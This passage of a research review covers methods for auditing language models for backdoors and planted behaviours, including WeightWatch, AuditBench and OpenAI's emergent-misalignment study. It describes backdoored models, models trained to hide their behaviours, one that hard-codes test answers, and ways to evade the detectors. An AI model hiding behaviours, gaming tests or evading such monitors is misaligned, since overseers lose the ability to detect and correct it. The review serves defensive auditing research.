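In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the two matrices through which the attention and feed-forward parts add to the model's running activation. They keep the 20 strongest $u_i$ from each matrix, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. The monitor flags a new conversation if any token's similarity falls outside the recorded range for any direction, and then widens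 that range to include it. It keeps separate ranges for user and assistant tokens and ignores the last three layers.

If ordinary conversations are independent draws from one population, the chance that the newest of $n$ conversations raises a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, where $t$ is the number of directions. The newest conversation is equally likely to hold any rank, so for each direction it sets a new maximum with probability $1/n$ and a new minimum with the same probability. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the bound is 4%. The measured rates were well below this, as expected if many directions leave their ranges on the same conversations.

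About 50,000 conversations served for calibration, two thirds of them from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and one third from UltraChat, which is synthetic. The backdoored models would comply with harmful requests if the trigger was present. Some came from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, some from full fine-tuning, and some from reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. The monitor read each prompt before the model answered, and then the answer as well:

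| Training method | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several phrases together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several phrases | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A stated year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A phrase about OpenAI | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
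| Full fine-tuning | Two phrases together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two phrases | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their results as flagging 93% to 100% of triggered completions across nine setups, with fewer than 1% false positives, but this holds for only eight of the nine. In the ninth, two of the possible triggers were "2024" and "OpenAI", which they think appeared too often in the calibration conversations. When they retrained that model with invented words as triggers, the share of flagged prompts rose to 52.5%, but the share of flagged completions only reached 69.7%, so common words can explain only part of the problem.

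The fully fine-tuned models were also favourable cases, because half of their 1,252 training examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor was one of the main things they learned. A malicious developer could hide the same backdoor in a much larger fine-tune that teaches many other things, and the backdoor's direction might then fall outside the top 20.

### The same backdoor with ten examples and with 313

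Zhong and Raghunathan compared their directions with two methods that depend on text, using one of the models trained on poisoned feedback. They had 313 harmful prompts, 313 harmless ones with similar wording, and copies of the harmful prompts with the trigger added. One method, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the set included all 313 of them, but not when it included only ten.

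Ten triggered prompts out of 636 is 1.6%, a much larger share than an auditor could expect to collect by chance. The model and the method stayed the same, so only the number of triggered prompts can account for the failure. The result illustrates that a method can completely miss a backdoor when few of its prompts contain the trigger. It does not show that a dictionary would need as many triggered prompts, because dictionaries, unlike principal components, are designed to find rare directions.

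They also built probes from generic contrasts, like Anthropic's. One used the difference between a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. Another used the difference between a request for something the model usually says and a request for something it usually doesn't. These probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but only imperfectly separated triggered from untriggered ones. Generic sentences had worked much better on the sleeper agents, so the success of generic contrasts seems to depend on how the backdoor got into the model.

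One of the directions from the weights cleanly separated the triggered prompts, whether or not the request was harmful. Without triggered prompts, an auditor could not have picked this direction out of more than a thousand. The monitor tracks all of them, so the auditor doesn't have to pick. Across five models with poisoned feedback, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler monitor, which measured only how much the fine-tuned and base models' activations differed, flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%. Safety training also changes activations, and an auditor cannot distinguish it from a backdoor by the size of the change alone.

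### An alarm on arrival

With WeightWatch, the auditor does not have to choose training text. The method analyzes the weights, so the formal argument about two models with the same dictionary does not apply to it.

A dictionary's training text needs to include the trigger, but the monitor works best when its calibration conversations don't, because the trigger's activations are then more likely to fall outside the recorded range. The auditor still has to choose those conversations, but can use ordinary traffic without worrying about which dangers it leaves out. However, the monitor may also flag harmless text that is unlike the calibration set, such as text in a language the set doesn't include.

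The auditor learns nothing about the trigger until somebody uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan say they cannot detect the backdoor if no triggered example appears in the conversations. For the hypothetical coding assistant that sabotages water-pump software, the monitor might raise an alarm at the first request about a pump, in time to block the answer, but somebody would have to distinguish that alarm from false ones. Because the monitor widens its range after each alarm, it might miss later requests about pumps.

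The method also needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base, they still caught every triggered prompt for two of the five poisoned-feedback models, but for another the monitor did no better than chance. If the flaw was already in the base model, or if the developer never released one, there is no useful difference to decompose. Zhong and Raghunathan add that someone who knows the method could evade it by reordering the model's internal dimensions, although an auditor could notice this from how much the weights appear to have changed.

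### Naming a direction

An auditor who wants to learn about a model before release has to find out what each direction responds to, and here Zhong and Raghunathan return to text. They ran three widely used chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same million conversations, 800,000 from WildChat and 200,000 from UltraChat. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten from each end in at most ten words. They read some of these labels, had another model point out interesting ones, and counted keywords:

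| Word in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Math or formula | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Politics or political | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Nobody had planted these behaviors. To check the emoji result, the auditors gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would suit the response. Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The auditors know of no earlier report of Qwen's habit, so it counts as a discovery. In OLMo's public fine-tuning data, they also found prompts for Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the examples.

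These findings are harmless, and all concern things people ordinarily discuss with chatbots. The auditors could only label something as requests for Midjourney prompts because the million conversations included such requests. In a test with a known answer, Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The books came up in 94 of the conversations at the extremes of its directions, and in no more than four for any of the other five models they compared. The auditors found the subject without having to guess it, but only because WildChat's users had written about Harry Potter.

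The labels miss a lot of content. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of OLMo's labels mentioned politics. Two of the ten conversations at one end of a Llama direction were about Chinese political doctrine, but the short label described only text that broke off in mid-sentence. No label for any of the three models contained the words "weapon", "bomb" or "dangerous". The absence of these words isn't a sign of safety, since a label describes only what most of ten conversations share.

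In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) name such directions without using any conversations. They multiply a direction by a matrix that approximates the effect of the model's remaining layers, then pass the result through the model's output layer to rank every token in the vocabulary. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, a good ranking would put "whale" near the top. They fitted their best matrix using 64 passages of WikiText and some labelled tasks unrelated to backdoors.

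The method was tested on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B in 12 settings, and in 11 of them a word naming the behaviour was among the first ten tokens. Half of the settings used models with extra training to leave no trace on ordinary text, which hurt methods that compare activations or outputs but barely affected this one. The score requires choosing the target word in advance, whereas an auditor would have to notice a word such as "whale" in lists of tokens from many directions and layers.

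They also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A related method from Petrowitsch and colleagues, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. A word that stands out in the weights is therefore one the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, and the auditor still has to test whether it activates any behaviour.

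*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) focuses on finding the trigger before anyone uses it. For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar measures how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on it. Ranking tokens by this measurement alone is nearly useless because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens; the measurements from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes how many standard deviations the suspect model's value for each token lies above the average for a few clean fine-tunes of the same base.

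In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a small model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It also ranked an exact trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar sees this as an instance of Kaneko's argument that if someone can install a trigger by training on poisoned data, a defender can reconstruct it.

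This method comes closest to avoiding the circularity, because the auditor doesn't have to guess the text or the trigger. But the models are small, the task is artificial, and the result holds only if the attacker doesn't know the method. When Khilar trained the backdoor with a penalty on the same statistic, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked on every attempt. Resetting all the weights the method uses to their base values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so those weights contain a trace of the trigger but aren't what makes the backdoor work.

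*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, suggests that a short list of candidate words would still be valuable. It tested candidate strings and ranked them by how often each set off the bad behaviour, which recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked. Three methods that build a string step by step to provoke the behaviour never recovered the trigger, and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. The ranking can only find a trigger that is on the list, and the tester must know which behaviour to count.

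### A language model that reads weights

All of these methods for reading weights depend on a base model. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, try to do without one by training a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to answer questions about another network's weights. They convert each row of a weight matrix into a vector that the language model can process like a word, and add a question in English, such as whether the network has dead neurons. The language model answers from a short fixed list, and the score is based on how strongly its output favors a suspicious answer.

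The networks under examination have one layer and about 2,000 weights, and they sort sequences of four tokens into ten classes. Kabra and colleagues trained the oracle on about 4,400 of them. Some were normal and the rest had deliberate faults, such as noisy weights or an exaggerated attention pathway, but none had a backdoor. They then tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. When the trigger was always at the start of the sequence, the area under the ROC curve was 0.93. It fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, for which the table compares the oracle with the best of their hand-built statistics:

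| Backdoor | Hand-built statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trigger at the start, trained to look normal to the statistics | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Trigger at the start, trained only weakly | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The hand-built statistic measures the attention pathway that carries information from the start of the sequence to the end. It works well on backdoors that use this pathway strongly and is no better than chance on the others. The oracle's performance drops less when the attack changes, which matters more to an auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect.

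The audit uses no text, but choosing the faults for training still requires a guess. In one of these faults, a particular token forces a particular answer wherever it appears, which Kabra and colleagues acknowledge is close to a backdoor. The faults also emphasise the attention pathway, and the oracle did worst on the backdoor that mostly bypasses it. Because the auditor is guessing how a danger would look in the weights, rather than what it is about, one guess may cover many subjects. For example, a backdoor for water pumps and one for bank transfers could leave similar traces.

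The oracle flagged 20% of clean networks at the setting that caught 94% of backdoors whose trigger came at the start. If one network in 100 had such a backdoor, fewer than one flagged network in 20 would have one. The oracle doesn't identify the trigger, and the tests included only single-token triggers. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in whole weight matrices would take too much computation beyond a few million weights, about a thousandth of the size of the language model that reads them.

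## AuditBench: planted behaviours and the prompts used to look for them

When an audit misses a backdoor, it is often hard to tell whether the auditor lacked the right text or misread the evidence. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a benchmark that helps separate these failures. They planted known behaviours in 56 language models and had the same automated auditor examine each model with different tools. They also published the prompts behind the tools, so anyone can check whether those prompts mentioned the subject of a planted behaviour.

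### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

The benchmark covers 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model leans towards Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another refuses to share information that a user might use to harm animals. None depends on a meaningless string, so an auditor could in principle guess the subject of each.

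Every model started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and answers as "PRISM-4", a fictional assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research. The team planted each behaviour in two ways. The first was to train on demonstrations, which were conversations where a version of Claude Sonnet played PRISM-4 with the behaviour. Of these, 3,000 were designed to bring the behaviour out or nearly do so, and another 3,000 began with ordinary requests. The second was to train on documents that describe the behaviour instead of giving examples of it. Claude Opus 4.1 invented a story in which researchers discover the behaviour in PRISM-4, and a smaller Claude model turned the story into 40,000 documents.

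Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. In the first release, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained models on about 9%. The team therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which another model questioned the target and a filter rewrote any answer that amounted to a confession. The second was KTO, which learns from good and bad examples, with confessions as the bad ones. Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways, and each resulting model was trained with either method, which gives the 56 models.

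The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to the target, keeps a log and ends with up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if another model judges that any of the guesses captures that behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an earlier game with human auditors, three of four teams found an objective that researchers had planted in a model.

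The rules favour the auditor. The agent knows that somebody has planted a behaviour, and it isn't penalised for wrong answers as long as one of its ten guesses is right. A company auditing its own model before release doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to investigate every false lead.

### The dictionary tool and its 50 prompts

With the dictionary tool, the agent can request a fixed report on the target but cannot choose the prompts behind it. To produce the report, the team:

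1. ran the target on 50 prompts and recorded its activations at layer 50;
2. kept the 50 features that fired most strongly at each token;
3. had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove features whose names concerned punctuation, formatting or other low-level matters;
4. had the same model score, from 0 to 1, how well each token's remaining features fit a single theme, and dropped tokens that scored below 0.4.

The agent then reads the names of the features that remain.

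Nearly all of the 50 prompts invite the model to reveal a secret. One asks what it would reveal in debug mode, another asks what its creators would not want the user to know, and a third asks for a diary entry about its day. At least 47 of them neither mention regulation or Anthropic nor set a programming problem. The prompts are generic because they don't name a behaviour, but they are still based on a guess that a model with a hidden behaviour will represent it when someone asks about secrets. Each prompt comes with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation, which identifies the model as PRISM-4 from Nexus Research.

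Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the dictionary on the original Llama's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chat logs used in the refusal experiment. Goodfire had compared several training texts on a smaller Llama model and found that these logs gave the most effective features for chat applications (*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*). The planted behaviours had no influence on the dictionary, which can describe a target only in terms of features learned from earlier users' conversations.

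McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) report in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that Goodfire also removed about 3.5% of the features, including dead ones, before releasing the dictionary. They write that most of the harmful features in these smaller models concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. The removal probably made little difference to AuditBench, whose behaviours are not of that kind. But an auditor checking whether a model dwells on violent crime could find the relevant features missing even though the training text had produced them. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the removed features.

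The two filters also involve a guess about which features matter. On an average token, 121 features of this dictionary fire, so keeping the top 50 discards more than half before any filtering. The team then instructs Haiku to exclude generic assistant behaviour and date fields, and to reject groups of features about the assistant's communication style. The remaining features are mostly about subject matter. One planted behaviour, becoming much more cheerful as a conversation goes on, might show up mainly in features that the filters remove. The same could be true of a sleeper agent that responds to the year 2024. The team set the coherence threshold at 0.4 by trying different values on 12 models whose planted behaviours it knew, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour couldn't do.

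### Opposition to AI regulation

One planted behaviour is to express scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document-trained version with supervised training against confession, the results were:

| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 of 16 |
| Dictionary | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 15 of 16 |
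| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 15 of 16 |

The dictionary tool returned features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it noticed the bias. The agent found this behaviour even though the 50 prompts almost certainly did not touch on its subject. The dictionary's training text must have done so, since the dictionary had these features.

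Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration from 672 combinations of 56 models and 12 tools. If the dictionary had no effect, a gap as wide as 1 versus 8 successes would occur by chance in between 1% and 2% of such comparisons, so several could appear among the 672. But luck is an unlikely explanation for this one because the features identified the right subject.

It is less clear why features about regulation fired on questions about secrets. The name in the system prompt may be the reason. The model had been trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's views on regulation, so the name alone may have activated those features. Running the same prompts without the name would test this. If the name was the cause, the result is weak evidence about models that have not been trained on 40,000 documents linking their name to a fault.

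Another possibility is that questions about monitoring and hidden agendas activate features for AI governance in any version of Llama. Because the tool's filters do not subtract features that fire in the unmodified model, these features would then appear in the reports on the other models too. They would be useful only for the model in which the team happened to plant a view on regulation.

### Asking a second model about the activations

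Activation oracles did better than the dictionary on this behaviour, using the same 50 prompts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the activations enter at those positions. If $v_i$ is an activation from the target and $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, after its second layer, the oracle continues with

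$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The formula gives every inserted vector the same length as the oracle's own activation, so only the direction of $v_i$ matters.

Training an oracle also requires choosing text. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about an instruction the target has received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it predicts the words before or after a stretch of text, with half the text taken from conversations and half from the kind of text used in pretraining. All the training activations came from the original model, not from versions with something planted in them.

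Even so, the oracles detected some things that fine-tuning had put into a model. In one test, 20 models hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method that reads a model's internals did so 4% of the time. In another test, where the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. In these tests, the auditors knew what kind of secret to ask about. In AuditBench, the team asked the oracle the same default question for every model, which is closer to a real audit.

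*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have just read the text. Such reconstruction is unlikely to explain the 14 successes on regulation, because the text around the activations didn't mention regulation. But Sheshadri and colleagues report that the oracle's answers were sometimes too general or too noisy to guide an investigation.

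### Praise for Anthropic researchers

Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that read its internals helped.

The most obvious reason is that at least 47 of the 50 prompts give no sign that the user works at Anthropic. The closest asks the model to imagine an interview with an AI safety researcher, without naming an employer. The problem seems to be a gap in what the inspection prompts covered, and improving the dictionary's training text would not necessarily have fixed it.

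But the prompts did not mention regulation either, and the features for it still fired. The training data for the document-trained version of this model also included 40,000 documents linking the name PRISM-4 to the planted behaviour, so features for Anthropic or researchers might have fired for the same reason. The published results don't show whether the dictionary lacks suitable features, the features did not fire, or the filters removed them as features about AI systems.

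Sampling user turns from the model worked much better. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation. With this tool, the auditor inserts the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes what a user might say. It produced messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems." The agent then sent these messages itself, saw the lavish praise and compared it with how the model treated other users. When a second model wrote the conversations leading up to the sampled turn, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and in 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained version. Both versions had supervised training against confession.

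This avoids much of the guesswork in choosing inspection prompts because the model supplies the text. It probably worked so well here because the model had recently trained on conversations with Anthropic researchers. The demonstration-trained version learned the behaviour from such conversations, and both versions trained on another 1,000 demonstrations during the training against confession. A commercial chatbot trains on far more varied conversations. If only one in a million of its training conversations included the dangerous kind of user, that user would probably appear about as rarely in sampled turns.

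An auditor could also use the sampled turns as inspection prompts for a dictionary. The agent in AuditBench could not do this, because its dictionary tool always reports on the same 50 prompts. With a prompt from an Anthropic researcher, the auditor could at least see whether any features fire differently than they do for other users.

### Hard-coded test cases

When a third model gets an impossible programming problem, it writes code that returns the expected answers to the tests and presents this as a complete solution. The dictionary tool returned relevant features, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not find the behaviour.

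None of the 47 or more prompts sets a programming problem, although several mention debugging, source code or error logs. As with regulation, the published results don't show whether the same features would fire in the unmodified Llama. The dictionary had a relevant feature that fired on the available prompts, and the agent could see the feature and its accurate label, so poor coverage does not explain the agent's failure.

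Still, the agent learned only the subject from the label. Most models that recognise a programming contest solve its problems honestly or fail to solve them, so the agent also had to guess what this model might do wrong. To find the fault, it had to think of giving the model a problem with no solution and checking whether the code did more than satisfy the tests. The model that opposed regulation required less guesswork, because asking for its opinion of a few laws was enough to reveal the behaviour.

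### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent to find out how often the agent was at fault. They gave each tool's outputs on a target to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one at a time, with a description of the planted behaviour. Claude judged whether each output would help an auditor find the behaviour, and a tool passed if at least 10% of its outputs were judged helpful. When a tool fails, its outputs contain too little evidence, whether because of the prompts, the dictionary or the filters. If the tool passes but the agent still fails, the agent had evidence but did not guess the behaviour correctly.

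The judge's task is much easier than the agent's because the judge knows the answer. A feature for programming contests looks like a strong clue to someone who knows that the model cheats on programming tests, but is less striking in a long list that also includes cookery and geography. For the dictionary, this test also used a single prompt, which asked the model its goal, so its result does not exactly reflect what the agent saw.

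The team found several reasons for the gap. Agents often neglected a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text without chat markers, they never did so. When they could write the beginning of the model's answer (prefilling), they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. Some tools also distracted them. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, adds a direction to its activations, and the model often responded by admitting to faults it didn't have. On the document-trained models with supervised training against confession, this tool lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points compared with chat alone.

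### Petri and its seed instructions

The clearest example of a poor choice of text in AuditBench comes from Petri, a tool for automated behavioural testing, and involves no interpretability. When Anthropic released Petri, it tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions (*Petri*, 2025). A seed instruction is a short, plain-language description of something to investigate. An auditor model uses it to invent a realistic situation and hold a conversation of several turns with the target model. Other models act as judges and score the conversations so that people can read the most worrying ones. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

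Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 of Petri's default seeds three times on each target model, which produced about 318 conversations per model. A judge scored each conversation for bizarre and for concerning behaviour, and the investigating agent received summaries of the 50 with the highest scores. Its success rate was 30.9%, lower than the 35.5% for an agent that could only chat.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that most of the seeds give the target a chance to commit sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours. A seed about sabotaging a company's servers, for example, is unlikely to bring out a model's planted opinion on AI regulation.

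Narrow seeds can explain why the summaries were unhelpful, but not why they did harm. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without Petri. Half of those agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents without Petri almost never considered. Agents also sometimes misinterpreted relevant summaries. For the model that becomes more cheerful over time, the summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for a tendency to agree with the user.

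Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios. AuditBench used the first version, so it did not test them. More scenarios should improve coverage, but someone still has to think of each one.

### Prompts written by a second model

The best results came from tools that used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write many different prompts. The agent can give Haiku a hint, such as a subject to explore, but doesn't have to. Haiku then writes 20 or 100 scenarios, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. Sheshadri and colleagues built three tools of this kind, for prefilling, user-turn sampling and text completion, with average success rates from 51.6% to 58.0%.

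In text completion, the target continues a passage of raw text, such as the opening of a letter or an internal memo. This worked particularly well on the document-trained models, which had learned their behaviours from similar passages. A model that does not reveal its behaviour in conversation may still continue a document that describes that behaviour.

This success comes partly from better coverage, since 100 varied prompts are more likely to touch on the right subject than the handful an agent would write itself. It also comes from better use of the tools, since an agent that would have tried text completion once, or not at all, now gets 100 results from a single request. Agents with the plain version of text completion succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the new version found reliably in document-trained models, but this comparison does not separate the two causes.

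The writer of the prompts was also told that the planted behaviour is not harmful or toxic, but relates to more general worries about AI safety and alignment. Someone who didn't know the list of behaviours could not have ruled out toxic ones. This hint let the writer avoid prompts about bombs and fraud and concentrate on goals, values and opinions. The team did not report results without the hint, so its effect is unknown.

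The results also depended on how the team had trained the target models. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given supervised training not to confess, but in 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and given KTO training not to confess. On the second kind, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training best represents the difficulty of auditing future models. If it is the second, the dictionary and the varied prompts may be of little use for auditing them.

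### A fault that nobody meant to plant

Sheshadri and colleagues list several other limitations. They trained each behaviour into its model directly. Such narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the activations, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults develop more diffusely. Their main results all come from one base model, and the tools might have done better with more tuning.

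AuditBench also did not remove whatever faults Llama already had. An agent that discovered one would have found a real problem, but the scoring would count it as a wrong guess because it gives credit only for finding the planted behaviours.

In a separate search, the team had a model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations to look for behaviour that had not been planted. The search found one behaviour that the team could reproduce. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the target finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. Almost all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's good answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. For the worst-affected model, the rate fell from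 66.3% to 0.6% in a test on 20 prompts.

The auditors found this fault without looking for it and without using a dictionary. It was common and did not depend on the subject of the conversation, so almost any set of prompts would have brought it out. The reader also flagged rarer oddities, but the team reproduced them in less than 1% of about 17,000 further attempts and concluded that they might be accidents of sampling. A real fault that appears only on an unusual subject could look much the same unless someone repeats the test on that subject.

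## Audits of released models

The agents in AuditBench knew that somebody had planted a behaviour, but an auditor of a commercial model may be looking for something its developers neither intended nor noticed. Zhong and Raghunathan found a harmless example in the weights, Qwen's tendency to use emoji. Other researchers have used dictionaries to look for more serious traits in models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Anthropic.

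### How bad advice made GPT-4o malicious

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The researchers deliberately trained the model on bad advice but did not train it to be malicious in general, so the case falls between a planted behaviour and a natural one.

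To find out what had changed inside the model, the OpenAI team trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, using about 136 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining documents. The team chose this text because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining, not because the text had any connection to malice.

The team then ran the chat model on inspection prompts before and after fine-tuning. The prompts were 44 questions that Betley and colleagues had used to bring out the misbehaviour, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature $i$, the team computed

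$$\Delta_i=\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the feature's average strength over all tokens except those in the system prompt. It averaged this change over nine models trained on different kinds of bad answers, ranked the features by it and kept the top 1,000.

A feature can become stronger without causing the malice, so the team tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. It steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that made the answers most malicious. It then adjusted each one's strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and selected the ten with the largest effect. The feature with the largest effect, which the team named "toxic persona", was tenth in the original ranking. Adding it made GPT-4o answer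 like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made them less malicious.

Steering with this feature also made the original model better at predicting every set of bad advice and worse at predicting almost every set of good advice. This may explain why such narrow training has broad effects. A model can easily produce bad advice about cars by imitating a malicious character, and it then takes on the character's other habits too.

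The feature's label depended on the text used to label it. In web documents, the feature fired most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat logs, it fired on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the chatbot to play an unscrupulous character. It separated such jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96. Either label would worry an auditor, but the auditor would need the chat logs to see the connection with jailbreaks.

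This result is evidence against a strong form of the circularity argument, in which a dictionary has no feature for a danger unless somebody chose the text with that danger in mind. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, a dictionary of this size would probably have a feature for any concept that appears about once in 2 million tokens, or some 65,000 times in OpenAI's text. This is a rough guide, because the rule comes from another model and dictionary design. Malicious and sarcastic characters are common enough on the web to meet that threshold easily, but an obscure laboratory technique might be too rare.

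The steering results also suggest that GPT-4o uses the same representation when it reads a villain's words as when it gives a villain's answers. The case for using documents about a danger assumes this kind of overlap. But researchers discovered the feature's importance using prompts they already knew would elicit misbehaviour.

### The same ranking without the test questions

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these questions gave them an unfair advantage. They therefore repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset in place of the 44 questions:

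| Feature | Rank with test questions | Rank with fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

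The toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features all stayed in the top 100 of 2.1 million. An auditor reading the top 100 labels would probably notice them. To learn whether they caused any harm, the auditor would still need questions on which to measure the effect of steering. The team says it does not know how well that step would work without the test questions. The fine-tuning data was also unusually favourable, because every example contained a bad answer. If only a few did, the average change in the relevant features could be much smaller.

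The team varied the share of bad answers in the training data but measured the features on the same 44 questions. The toxic persona feature became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model's answers to those questions still showed no malice. Malicious answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This is good evidence that the dictionary can add something to ordinary testing, because it revealed a change that wasn't visible in the answers, although the team already knew which feature to watch.

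The toxic persona feature also gave some warning of a different fault. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on automated tests. This model gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, but the feature fired more strongly in it than in a model trained without such answers. In other tests, the model trained on cheating answers was more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

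The toxic persona feature would also have missed some malicious answers. After brief fine-tuning on text written by people, some versions of GPT-4o gave slightly garbled answers, a few of them malicious, with little activity in the feature. The team thinks this is a separate effect related to incoherence.

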